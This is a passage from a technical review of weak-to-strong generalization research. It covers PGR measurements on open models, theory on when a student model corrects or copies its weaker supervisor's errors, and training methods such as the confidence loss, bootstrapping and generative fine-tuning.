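To test the theory on real models, Xue and colleagues had 28 smaller language models supervise Qwen-7B and computed the overlap from the models' activations, without using any correct labels. The overlap correlated strongly with the student's error. On a commonsense dataset, among supervisors with activations of at most 8,000 dimensions, the overlap still predicted the student's error well, while the number of dimensions predicted it poorly. The overlap measure has four adjustable settings, which makes a close fit easier to obtain. Each experiment held the student fixed, and none used chess or reward modelling, so although the theory could explain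 why PGR falls with student size on chess, nobody has shown that it does.

### Later measurements on open models

The 2023 results are hard to repeat exactly because the smaller models of the GPT-4 family are not public and the ChatGPT comparison data are proprietary. Later groups have mostly used open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter student is about 23 times as large as a 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor, while the widest gap between supervisor and student in the original experiments was a factor of ten million in compute. The later measurements therefore cover only the narrower gaps, and evidence on very wide ones still comes mainly from Burns and colleagues.

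*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) includes plain training on weak labels as a baseline for a method that filters the labels. For multiple-choice questions, it averages accuracy over five benchmarks, three of which are also among the 22 datasets of the original study. Instead of PGR, it reports the improvement over the untrained student from weak labels as a share of the improvement from correct labels. The two PGR columns in the following table are calculated from the paper's published accuracies.

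| Supervisor and student | Untrained student | Plain training | Correct labels | Baseline PGR | PGR | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B → 7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 72% | 85% | 48% |
| OLMo2 1B → 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 81% | 83% | 12% |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 1.7B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 74% | 96% | 86% |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 69% | 93% | 76% |
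| Qwen3 0.6B → 8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 76% | 96% | 82% |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 78% | 97% | 87% |

These PGRs are much higher than those of 2023, but the models had most of each score before training began. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model has a PGR of 83%, although plain training improved its accuracy by less than one point, while training on correct labels improved it by 7.4 points. The last column better measures what the supervision achieved. It is the PGR minus the baseline PGR, divided by one minus the baseline PGR.

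The PGRs are also high because Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the small models as supervisors without fine-tuning them first. These models scored 43.1% (OLMo2) and 52.6% (Qwen3). Fine-tuning them on correct answers, as Burns and colleagues did with their supervisors, would have raised the weak performance and narrowed the gap. In *Trust Functions*, this step takes the smallest Qwen3 model from 52.6% to 61.9%.

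As the student grows, the share of the improvement recovered stays between 76% and 87% for Qwen3, with no clear direction, and drops from 48% to 12% for OLMo2. Two OLMo2 students are too few to establish a trend, but neither family clearly shows the rise in scores seen in 2023.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained the smallest models on their own answers. OLMo2 1B improved from 43.1% to 49.0%, almost as much as it did with correct labels (49.6%). Qwen3 0.6B improved from 52.6% to 59.2%, against 61.9% with correct labels. A model's own answers cannot contain facts it doesn't have, so much of the benefit of fine-tuning on these benchmarks probably comes from learning what kind of answer the task requires. This fits the idea that weak labels elicit ability more than they teach it. It also means high scores on such benchmarks are weak evidence about tasks where the model has to learn which of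 several hard answers is right.

The same study trained reasoning on competition mathematics. A supervisor, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote solutions to problems, and the students trained on its answers by reinforcement learning. The test was the AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, on which the supervisor scored 4.27%. A 4-billion-parameter student improved from 10.9% to 19.6% with plain training on the supervisor's answers and to 22.9% with correct answers. An 8-billion-parameter student improved from 18.9% to 26.0% and 27.4% respectively. The implied PGRs are 82% and 94%, and the students achieved 72.5% and 83.5% of the improvement that correct answers gave. The supervisor's answers gave most of the benefit of correct ones despite its low test score, but it labelled problems from a different collection, on which it may have been right much more often. An 8-billion-parameter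 model that trained on its own answers also reached 26.8%, so here again much of the gain did not depend on having a separate supervisor.

Other groups have recovered much less of the gap. Guo and Yang's negative scores on moral judgments and school mathematics show that a student does not always beat its supervisor when both are small open models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Llama-3.2-1B supervised Llama-3.1-8B on text classification. When training and test data came from the same source, the supervisor scored 69.74%, the plainly fine-tuned student 70.23% and the ceiling model 71.33%, for a PGR of 31%. When the test data differed from the training data, they scored 68.17%, 68.60% and 72.15%, for a PGR of 11%.

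The student gained about the same amount over the supervisor in both cases, 0.49 and 0.43 points. PGR fell by about two-thirds almost entirely because the ceiling was further above the supervisor on the unfamiliar data. The drop is probably real, since it is larger than the variation between the three training runs would explain. The larger model's advantage grew on unfamiliar data, but weak labels brought out no more of it. A human supervisor who can label only easy or familiar cases would be in a similar position.

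*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) examines the size of the gap with a different training method and measures improvements in alignment instead of accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter student improved significantly more with a supervisor of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, which agrees with the 2023 finding that better supervisors help. Improvement was also greater when a 3-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one than when a 1.5-billion-parameter model supervised a 3-billion-parameter one. The paper attributes this to the larger student, but the supervisor was larger too, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

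Chess has received less of this attention, and the 2023 curves appear to be the main evidence on how plain fine-tuning scales there. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used chess puzzles, but their open models solved none of them before training, so the students had no measurable skill to lose, unlike the GPT-4 family. The researchers report that, in chess as in their other domains, students trained on the supervisor's labels with the doubtful ones filtered out match students trained on correct labels. This is encouraging for the method, but it doesn't settle whether PGR still falls when a student that already plays well learns from a much weaker player.

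Two studies from 2026 give newer evidence on reward modelling. Wen and colleagues measured plain training on chat preferences, mathematics and code as a baseline for their AI agents to improve on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues trained reward models on six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Their supervisors had 1 or 1.7 billion parameters and their students 8 billion. In this setting, students often come close to the ceiling on the dataset they trained on, which looks like a large improvement on the 10% recovered in 2023.

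An extreme PGR is mostly a sign that the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is too small for the score to work. Le and colleagues report a PGR of 1,537.5% for the confidence loss on one dataset and −1,315.4% for another training method on a different dataset. If the student trained with the confidence loss gained a point and a half over its supervisor, the ceiling model would have been only about a tenth of a point above the supervisor. The gains in accuracy are more modest. In one of the better cases for plain fine-tuning, a Qwen3 student beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on the dataset of harmlessness preferences it had trained on, and by 0.52 points on a different harmlessness dataset.

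Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on one dataset pulls the student's representations towards features peculiar to that dataset, at the expense of more general knowledge about good replies. To test this, they penalised the student for moving away from its pretrained representations. The penalty gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons of accuracy gains on familiar and unfamiliar data, which supports the explanation without proving it. The chess students that ended up worse than their untrained versions may have lost general knowledge in a similar way. The penalty did not always prevent such losses. One Qwen3 student trained with it beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on the helpfulness data used in training, but scored 2.61 points below the supervisor on another helpfulness dataset.

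## Why a student surpasses its supervisor or copies its mistakes

A student trained on weak labels corrects some of its supervisor's mistakes, but it also gets wrong some questions that the supervisor got right. PGR measures only the net effect. Researchers have tracked both effects during training, varied the kind of mistakes in the labels, and proved theorems about when the corrections outnumber the new errors.

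### Corrections and new mistakes

On a yes/no task, let *a* be the share of test questions that the supervisor gets right. Suppose the student corrects a share *w* of the supervisor's errors and spoils a share *r* of its correct answers. The student's accuracy is then *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*. Subtracting the supervisor's accuracy gives the gain, and dividing the gain by the gap gives

PGR = [(1 − a)w − ar] / (ceiling − a)

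If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student might correct 40% of the supervisor's errors and get wrong 5% of the questions the supervisor answered correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, the supervisor gets 300 wrong, and the student corrects 120 of these. The student also gets wrong 35 of the 700 that the supervisor got right. It therefore answers 85 more questions correctly than the supervisor, which is 8.5 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.425.

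Spoiled answers matter more as the supervisor improves, because there are more correct answers to spoil and fewer errors to correct. Suppose a supervisor is right 90% of the time, the ceiling is 95%, and the student still corrects 40% of the supervisor's errors (*w*) and spoils 5% of its correct answers (*r*). Out of 1,000 answers, the student corrects 40 and spoils 45, for a PGR of −0.1. A student beats a supervisor of accuracy *a* only if *w*/*r* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 2.3 at 70% accuracy and 9 at 90%.

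The same quantities determine student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer. In the first example they agree on 84.5% of questions. The other 15.5% consists of 12 points of corrections and 3.5 points of new mistakes. The gain in accuracy is therefore the disagreement minus twice the new mistakes, so it can't exceed the disagreement. A student beats its supervisor only if most of their disagreements are on questions the supervisor got wrong.

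Burns and colleagues measured agreement for plain fine-tuning on all three of their tasks and found it consistently high, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, *a*. Agreement above *a* means that the student copied the supervisor's errors more often than it got wrong what the supervisor had right, so the students were clearly imitating some mistakes. On yes/no tasks, agreement falls below the student's own accuracy exactly when the student has corrected more than half of the supervisor's errors. Students trained with the confidence loss, which strengthens a student's confidence in its own predictions, reached this point in a handful of settings.

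Chess has more than two possible answers, so a student can replace a wrong move with another wrong move. The formula for PGR still works if *w* counts only the errors that the student replaces with the right move. But a student that disagrees with a supervisor's error no longer necessarily corrects it, which fits the flat chess results in the previous section.

### Learning the task first and the mistakes later

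The training objective rewards copying, so with unlimited data, a student that fit the weak labels perfectly would replicate its supervisor. In practice, students see a limited number of examples once or a few times. Burns and colleagues measured students' accuracy against the correct labels during training. In reward modelling, accuracy typically rises throughout when supervisor and student are close in compute, but when the gap is large, it often rises at first and then starts to fall well before the student has seen every example once.

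In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises training examples, usually because it sees them repeatedly. Memorisation can't explain a fall in test accuracy during the first pass through the data, when every example is new to the student. The student must be learning something general about the supervisor's errors, which also affects its answers to the test questions. Early in training it mostly learns the task, and later it also learns to predict the supervisor's errors.

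To estimate how much PGR is lost by training too long, Burns and colleagues compared each student's final performance with its best performance during training, both measured against the correct labels. Stopping at the best point would have added about 5 points of PGR on reward modelling, a large gain for a task where plain fine-tuning recovers so little. On language tasks it would have added 15 points. Using the weak labels to decide when to stop achieves only about a third of that gain, because those labels contain the mistakes the student should avoid. These estimates are probably slightly high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck.

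Larger students agree less with their supervisors, although they have the most capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues found this even without early stopping. The trend was strongest on questions the supervisor got wrong, and it also appeared when they compared probabilities instead of final answers. They tentatively suggest that a pretrained model has difficulty fitting the errors of a smaller pretrained model from limited data. Distillation researchers had similarly reported that a model often fails to match another model's predictions even when it has ample capacity to do so.

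This finding is compatible with the greater overfitting at large gaps. A large student can reach a much higher peak than a small one, lose much of that advantage by the end of training, and still have copied fewer errors than a small student that stayed close to its supervisor throughout.

Making students copy less does not necessarily raise PGR. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students reproduced the supervisor's labels less well, especially early in training, but their final performance did not improve. Presumably they corrected more of the supervisor's errors but also got more of its correct answers wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

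### Errors that a student can predict

The supervisors in these experiments were small language models, whose errors have a particular pattern. To test how much the pattern matters, Burns and colleagues kept label accuracy fixed and changed only which labels were wrong.

One experiment tested a supervisor that the student could imitate perfectly. It used the internal activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first *k* features of these activations. It learned from 10,000 correct answers and labelled 13,000 more questions to train the student. The student was a linear classifier that used all the features, so it could express any rule the supervisor could. The student did not improve substantially on its supervisor, and the two agreed far more often than the supervisor was right.

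When labels of the same accuracy were instead made by flipping correct answers at random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

A student classifier learns which label is most likely for each kind of question. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, the most likely label is still the right one, and with enough examples the errors average out, so the student can surpass its supervisor. If the supervisor always mislabels the same kind of question, the most likely label for that kind is wrong, and more examples only reinforce the mistake.

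In a third experiment, Burns and colleagues combined the two sorts of error by adding random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student's performance was close to the supervisor's without the noise. The student had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

A student can therefore raise its PGR just by recovering from noise. In an invented example, a supervisor is right 80% of the time, and random noise lowers the accuracy of its labels to 70%. A student that removes the noise but otherwise copies the supervisor reaches 80%. If the ceiling is 90%, the student's PGR is 0.5 measured against the noisy labels but 0 measured against the original supervisor. The second figure is the relevant one for judging whether a model can avoid copying a human's misconceptions.

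In a wider test on the language datasets, Burns and colleagues compared a small model's labels with five synthetic sets that had the same number of errors. The errors were random in one set, fell on the longest prompts in another, and fell on the shortest prompts in a third. The other two sets were based on a strong model trained on correct labels, with errors placed where that model was least confident in one set and where it was most confidently correct in the other. PGR varied widely between the sets even though the labels were equally accurate.

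Training also progressed differently depending on the type of label error. With a small model's labels, the student often generalized well at first, then learned the supervisor's errors. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, a pattern that is easy to fit, the student overfit much faster. With random errors, it often kept improving until the end of training. Imitation is easiest when the prompt itself states the weak label, and in that experiment plain fine-tuning had a PGR of almost zero.

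Given these results, a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its student will perform. A rater who is wrong 30% of the time because of lapses would probably train a much better student than one who is wrong equally often because of a preference for long answers. When a small model is the supervisor, PGR depends on how predictable that model's errors are to the student, and human errors may be more or less predictable.

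### When disagreement measures the gain

If a student improves on its supervisor by not copying the supervisor's errors, the amount of error it doesn't copy should indicate how much it improves. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a theorem of this kind for tasks whose answers are numbers, such as predicting a molecule's solubility.

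Let T be the true function, W the supervisor's function and S the student's. The distance between two functions, d, is the average squared difference between their outputs, so d(W, T) is the supervisor's error. The student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and can choose any function from a set V that it can compute from this representation. Training picks the member of V closest to the supervisor's labels. The misfit, d(S, W), is the disagreement that remains. The theorem states that

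d(S, T) ≤ d(W, T) − d(S, W)

so the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. Two assumptions are needed besides the squared error: the true function must belong to V, and V must be convex, which means that any blend of two functions in V is also in V.

The proof is short. Start at S and move a small fraction *t* of the way towards T. Because V is convex, the new function is still in V, and because S is the closest member of V to W, the move cannot have brought it closer to W. Write ⟨f, g⟩ for the average of f(x)g(x). Expanding the square shows that the move changes the squared distance to W by

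−2t⟨W − S, T − S⟩ + t² d(S, T)

which must be at least zero for every *t* between 0 and 1. Dividing by *t* and letting it shrink towards zero gives ⟨W − S, T − S⟩ ≤ 0. In geometric terms, the triangle formed by W, S and T has an angle of at least 90 degrees at S. Expanding d(W, T) in the same way gives

d(W, T) = d(W, S) + d(S, T) − 2⟨W − S, T − S⟩

The last term adds zero or more, so d(W, T) is at least d(W, S) + d(S, T), which is the theorem.

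If V contains all linear functions of the representation, the student can move away from T as well as towards it. The angle is then exactly 90 degrees, and the gain equals the misfit. This happens in the mathematical example from Xue and colleagues in the previous section, where η was the share of signal in the supervisor's representation. For η = 0.6, the disagreement between supervisor and student on new data is η(1 − η), or 0.24, which equals the difference between the supervisor's error of 0.4 and the student's error of 0.16.

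If the student can imitate its supervisor perfectly, the supervisor's function W belongs to V, so the closest member of V to W is W itself. The misfit is then zero, and so is the gain that the theorem guarantees. In this account, the student improves because it cannot express all of its supervisor's mistakes.

Charikar and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic data, molecular properties, essay scores and French reviews of public services. Plots of the gain against the misfit largely followed the predicted line. For the molecular tasks, the student was a 12-layer network pretrained for 100 passes through the data, and the supervisors were two-layer networks pretrained for two passes.

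The assumptions matter more than these plots suggest. If the student can only get within ε of the true function, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to √ε, so even an ε of 0.01 can loosen it by on the order of 0.1. Training on a limited number of examples adds a further error that shrinks with the fourth root of that number, so halving this error takes 16 times as many examples.

These corrections are not negligible in the published results. For lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat), Charikar and colleagues list results for eight supervisors. In every case the student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit, so the gain was smaller than the misfit. On another dataset, four of the eight upper limits on the student's error were negative, although a squared error cannot be negative.

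The limit was still useful for ranking supervisors. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the supervisor for which error minus misfit is smallest. On two of the three molecular datasets, this rule picked the supervisor that produced the best student. On the third, it picked one whose student had an error of 5.00, when the best student had 3.84. The rule requires some correct labels to measure the supervisor's error.

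Disagreement can also mean that the student has become worse. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model with the better representation supervised the one with the worse, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The same thing happened without a swap when they pretrained both models on very little data, because an eight-layer student learned a worse representation than its two-layer supervisor. To use disagreement as a measure of progress, one has to know in advance that the student has the better representation, and a larger network doesn't guarantee that.

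The convexity assumption holds if the student trains only a final linear layer, but it generally fails when fine-tuning changes the whole network. Charikar and colleagues tried three non-convex sets of functions on synthetic data, and the gain still tracked the misfit. The assumption may therefore be stronger than necessary.

The restriction to squared error is more serious, since most published PGRs use accuracy on classification tasks, which Charikar and colleagues say their theory does not cover. For yes/no answers, the student's gain in accuracy over its supervisor is the share of answers on which the two disagree, minus twice the share that the supervisor got right and the student gets wrong. The disagreement is therefore an upper limit on the gain, whereas for squared error it is a lower limit. In the theory's setting, any disagreement moves the student towards the true function, but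 in classification the gain depends on which answers the student changes.

Measuring the misfit takes only unlabelled questions and the two models, which would be very useful for oversight. But the guarantee depends on whether the student can represent the correct answers, and that is unknown if the answers are unknown.

### Predicting the result from representations

A real student can in principle express most of its supervisor's mistakes, so knowing what it can express is usually not enough to predict which mistakes it will copy. Xue and colleagues instead consider how strongly each model represents the relevant features. With limited examples, a model learns mainly through the features it represents strongly and barely uses those it represents weakly.

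Their measure starts from a table, K, with one row and one column for each of the *n* training examples. Each entry is the inner product of two examples' representations and shows how similar they are to the model. They then compute

P = (K/n)(K/n + βI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and β stands for the strength of the regularization, anything in training that discourages complicated solutions. The matrix P acts as a filter on patterns of labels. It multiplies a pattern that the model represents with strength λ by λ/(λ + β). With β = 0.1, a prominent pattern (λ = 1) keeps 91% of its size and a faint one (λ = 0.01) keeps 9%. If *y* is the list of correct labels, Py is roughly what the model can learn of them.

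The argument then takes three steps. The supervisor learns about P_w y, so its errors are (I − P_w)y. The student trains on labels that contain these errors and passes everything through its own filter. The ceiling model applies the same filter to the correct labels, so student and ceiling model differ by

P_s(I − P_w)y

This vector formalizes the overlap between the two models' representations that the previous section described. Xue and colleagues prove that its squared norm divided by *n* equals the average squared difference between the student's and the ceiling model's predictions, apart from terms that vanish as the data grow.

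The correct labels still appear in this expression. To remove them, Xue and colleagues calculate the most that the matrix P_s(I − P_w) could stretch any list of labels. This requires only unlabelled examples and the two models' representations. The result gives an upper limit on the student's shortfall for labels of a given overall size, so it works better for ranking supervisors than for predicting a particular student's accuracy.

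They tested the ranking on 52 language models and 150 small transformers, testing the transformers on the molecular datasets that Charikar and colleagues had used. Besides the experiments with Qwen-7B, they had 22 text-embedding models supervise a stronger one on two datasets of moral judgments, training only a linear classifier. The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in every set-up. On the molecular tasks, some small supervisors produced better students than larger ones, probably because the small ones had been trained for longer. Unlike the supervisor's size, the measure reflected this.

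The measure predicts the student's error when the student is fixed and the supervisor varies. It does not predict PGR, because PGR also depends on each supervisor's own accuracy, which enters both the numerator and the denominator. An overseer without correct labels could use the measure to choose between supervisors, but not to learn what share of the gap any of them recovers. Tuning the measure's adjustable settings against the students' test errors would also require correct labels.

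In the theoretical example with η = 0.6, the student reproduces its supervisor's training labels almost exactly, including the mistakes, but still has a much smaller error than the supervisor on new data. It fits many of the mistakes through faint, noise-like features whose values differ on new questions, so those mistakes don't recur. Researchers call this benign overfitting. High agreement on the training questions is therefore a poor indicator of whether copying has done harm. In Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling experiments, though, accuracy fell on held-out questions, so some of what those students learned was harmful.

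### What pretraining contributes

These explanations assume that the student already represents the task better than its supervisor does. Yao and colleagues examined how pretraining produces that better representation. In their mathematical model, the student can copy its supervisor exactly, so the misfit theorem does not guarantee any gain. Any improvement over the supervisor comes from the student's starting point and how long it trains.

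Near the right answer, two forces act on the student. One pulls it towards that answer with a strength of at least μ times its distance from it. The other comes from the supervisor's errors and has a strength of at most φ. The pull towards the right answer is stronger whenever the distance is greater than φ/μ, so the student keeps getting closer until it is about φ/μ away. For example, if μ were 0.5 and φ were 0.1, it would get to within about 0.2.

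The argument holds only when the student is within a region around the truth. A student with random weights is far outside that region, but pretraining can place it inside. Yao and colleagues model pretraining as finding the most prominent direction in unlabelled data. For the functions they examined, the region they can guarantee has a radius of only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees, though in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees.

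The simulations also reproduced the rise and fall that Burns and colleagues had seen. Students that began well aligned with the truth soon passed their supervisor, levelled off, and then slowly drifted back towards its level. Students that began poorly aligned never passed it. The theorem is weaker than these results because it limits how far the student ends up from the truth but doesn't prove that the supervisor is further away.

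Yao and colleagues then used real students, the open language models Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, with 154 and 317 versions saved during pretraining. Supervisors of about 1 billion parameters labelled pairs of replies by helpfulness or harmlessness, and the researchers trained a linear classifier on top of each student's frozen weights. The earliest versions, including the first 15 of Pythia, essentially never beat their supervisors. Accuracy then rose with further pretraining and eventually levelled off, with fluctuations from one version to the next.

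The student's accuracy correlated more strongly with how well a linear classifier could read the concept from the model's activations than with the model's pretraining loss. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, this readability accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy. Some of that is unsurprising, since the students were linear classifiers on frozen activations. The main curves compare the student's accuracy with the supervisor's and do not express the result as a share of the gap. They therefore support the claim that pretraining is necessary for a gain, but not that PGR keeps rising with more pretraining.

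Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse how weak labels could bring out a skill that a model already partly has. They use a two-layer network and a reward that sums contributions from several skills, each corresponding to one direction in a space of *d* dimensions. Pretraining has already narrowed the target skill's direction to a subspace of *s* dimensions, so the student only needs the weak labels to find the direction within this much smaller space.

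Roughly s^(3/2) weakly labelled examples are provably enough for the student, regardless of *d*. The supervisor, which learns from correct labels on general inputs, needs about d^(p/2) × s^((p−2)/2), where *p* measures how hidden the skill's signal is. With d = 10,000, s = 100 and p = 4, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the student needs about 1,000 examples and the supervisor about 10 billion. These idealised figures are not realistic estimates, but they illustrate how many fewer examples it can take to elicit a skill than to teach it.

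Part of the saving in this analysis comes from having the student generate its own training inputs, which is not the usual procedure. Nearly all of these inputs concern the target skill. Awano and Suzuki also prove that the student keeps its other skills if the network devotes enough neurons to them, whereas standard fine-tuning on general inputs makes the network forget skills similar to the target.

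The accuracy that the theorem guarantees can be no better than the supervisor's accuracy in finding the direction, so the theorem does not show that the student surpasses its supervisor on the target skill. It explains why eliciting a skill may take little data, but it is compatible with a PGR of zero.

### Errors that supervisor and student share

A student is most likely to correct a supervisor's error if its own knowledge points to a different answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how similar two models' mistakes are and finds that knowledge that only one of the models has plays a crucial part in the student's gain.

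Raw agreement is misleading as a measure of similarity, because accurate models often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. Two models that each get 90% of yes/no questions right, with independent errors, agree on 82% of them. Two such models with 60% accuracy agree on 52%. The paper's measure therefore corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracies alone. By this measure, models' mistakes have become more alike as the models have become more capable.

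Errors shared by the supervisor and the ceiling model lower the highest accuracy a student could reach by combining their abilities. For example, the supervisor might have 70% accuracy and the ceiling model 90%. If all the ceiling model's errors fall on questions the supervisor also gets wrong, a student that is right whenever either model is right reaches 90%, for a PGR of 1. If their errors never coincide, such a student could reach 100%, for a PGR of 1.5. The usual ceiling doesn't reflect this difference because it is 90% in both cases.

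Similar mistakes are a particular concern when AI models supervise other AI models, since the supervisor may overlook the same errors as the model it supervises. The trend toward more similar mistakes comes from comparing models with each other, so it doesn't show whether their mistakes are also becoming more like people's.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar questions

A supervisor whose labels are mostly right can still teach the wrong rule. Suppose a rater always prefers the longer of two answers, and the longer answer is better 80% of the time. The labels are then 80% accurate, but the student can reach a lower training error by learning to pick the longer answer than by learning to pick the better one. Machine learning researchers call such a shortcut a spurious correlation. The student may look accurate until it is tested on questions where length no longer predicts quality.

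Burns and colleagues describe weak supervision as an unusually hard case of this problem. Most methods for correcting bias start from a known bias, such as poor performance on a minority group, and use it to rebalance the data or change the training. In weak-to-strong experiments, the student gets no information about which patterns in the supervisor's labels are biases.

Training on unrepresentative questions can also lower accuracy when every label is correct, as it did for the models that trained only on easy chess puzzles. To test this on language tasks, Burns and colleagues rated the difficulty of each example in some of the datasets by the smallest model that consistently got it right. They then trained models with correct labels on examples below a chosen difficulty, keeping the number of training examples constant, and tested them on examples of every difficulty. Harder training examples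 generally gave better accuracy, but large models that trained on easy ones often still did well.

Human supervisors may give wrong labels and also label an unrepresentative set of questions, because they can label some questions reliably, others badly and the hardest not at all. Burns and colleagues thought it unclear which problem would matter more for future systems. Most published PGRs concern wrong labels. The drop in PGR on unfamiliar text data, described in the previous section, suggests that scores from familiar data can be too optimistic.

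A student that gives biased answers may still have a good internal representation of the right ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found this in work on spurious correlations, and Burns and colleagues later found something similar with weak labels. On a subset of the language tasks, they used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the original strong model's activations, and it averaged 72% accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels first and then training the linear classifier on correct labels gave 78%, which was noticeably more accurate than the student fine-tuned only on weak labels.

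Fine-tuning on weak labels thus made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, though the student's own answers did not fully reflect this. The last step still relied on correct labels.

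## Training methods that raise the score

Plain fine-tuning on weak labels falls short for at least three reasons. Students copy some of their supervisor's mistakes, the difference in ability may be too large to close in one step, and the student may not already represent the task clearly. Burns and colleagues tested a remedy for each problem. Each remedy helped a great deal on one of the three kinds of task they studied, but none helped on all three.

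### The confidence loss

On a yes/no task, the student gives each question x a probability f(x) that the answer is yes, and the supervisor's label is another probability, f_w(x). Plain fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy between them, CE(f(x), f_w(x)), which is lowest when the student's probability equals the supervisor's. The confidence loss adds a second term:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

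Here f̂_t(x) is the student's current prediction, "hardened" to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much this prediction counts. Training on a single blended label, (1 − α) × f_w(x) + α × f̂_t(x), gives the same loss.

For example, suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.7 probability of being true, the student gives it 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student up towards 0.7. The blended label is 0.35 with α = 0.5 and 0.175 with α = 0.75. Both are below 0.4, so the student becomes more confident that the statement is false.

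The threshold moves during training so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as "yes". Without this adjustment, a student that leaned towards "yes" on nearly everything would be trained on its own bias. Half is the right share because the experimenters balanced the classes. On unbalanced tasks, the share would have to come from the supervisor's predictions. The adjustment had little effect for most pairs of models and datasets but mattered a lot in a few. It is practical only when there are few possible answers, so the method does not carry over directly to chess moves or written text.

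Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. The gradual start probably matters. If the threshold is near 0.5, then once α reaches 0.5, the blended label for an example the student marks "no" can't exceed 0.5. The weak label can then lower the student's confidence in that answer, but only training on other examples can reverse it. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early in training, and the student's answers after that, right or wrong, tend to persist.

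The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. GPT-4 trained this way on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5.

The confidence loss also worked as Burns and colleagues intended. Students agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping training at the best point according to the correct labels, instead of the weak ones, added about 15 points of PGR to plain fine-tuning but only about 5 to training with the confidence loss, because there was less overfitting left to prevent.

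The confidence loss made smaller students slightly worse. It also gave little or no benefit when supervisor and student were close in size, or when larger models did worse even with correct labels. This may be because reinforcing a student's own answers helps only if those answers are better than the supervisor's.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

In bootstrapping, the weak supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model instead of for the strong student directly. That model labels new data for a larger one, and so on up to the strong student. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models, with a fresh set of 50,000 chess puzzles for each step.

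This approach suits chess because plain fine-tuning recovers a good share of the performance gap when the gap is narrow and almost none when it is wide. In an invented example, a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and three progressively larger models would solve 40%, 60% and 80% after training on correct answers. If the largest learns directly from the supervisor with a PGR of 5%, it reaches 23%. If the supervisor instead trains the smallest model and each model trains the next, with a PGR of 40% at each step, the models reach 28%, 41% and 56%, and the PGR for the whole chain is 61%.

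Bootstrapping raised the performance gap recovered (PGR), most for the larger students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off with plain fine-tuning. In preliminary experiments, though, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because PGR on those tasks didn't fall as the gap widened, so smaller steps had no advantage. That explanation is incomplete, because even if PGR were 10% for gaps of every size, the three steps in the example above would recover 19% of the total gap, since each model starts from what the last one gained. Something must also make the later steps less productive. One possibility is that an intermediate model passes on mistakes it copied from its own supervisor, and the next model learns them as part of the task.

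Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, suggest that once AI far exceeds human ability, the strongest aligned model should replace people as the supervisor of the next one. Repeating this step would create a long chain of models. They did not test this part of their plan, and Burns and colleagues doubt that simple bootstrapping would be enough for models much smarter than their supervisors.

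### Generative fine-tuning

Generative fine-tuning is meant to make the task more prominent in the student, and so easier to elicit, before training on weak labels. The idea comes from earlier work in which a language model trained on online reviews, without their ratings, learned to represent clearly whether a review was positive or negative. Tracking this helps the model predict the next word of a review, so training reinforces it.

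In the reward-modelling experiment, Burns and colleagues used the text of every candidate reply, including those raters ranked worst, so the text did not directly reveal the raters' preferences.

Generative fine-tuning also helps models that are then trained on correct labels, so the ceiling model went through it too. Suppose a supervisor scores 64%, the student reaches 65.6% after generative fine-tuning, and the same step raises the ceiling from 70% to 72%. The PGR is then 20%, whereas using the old ceiling would overstate it as 27%.

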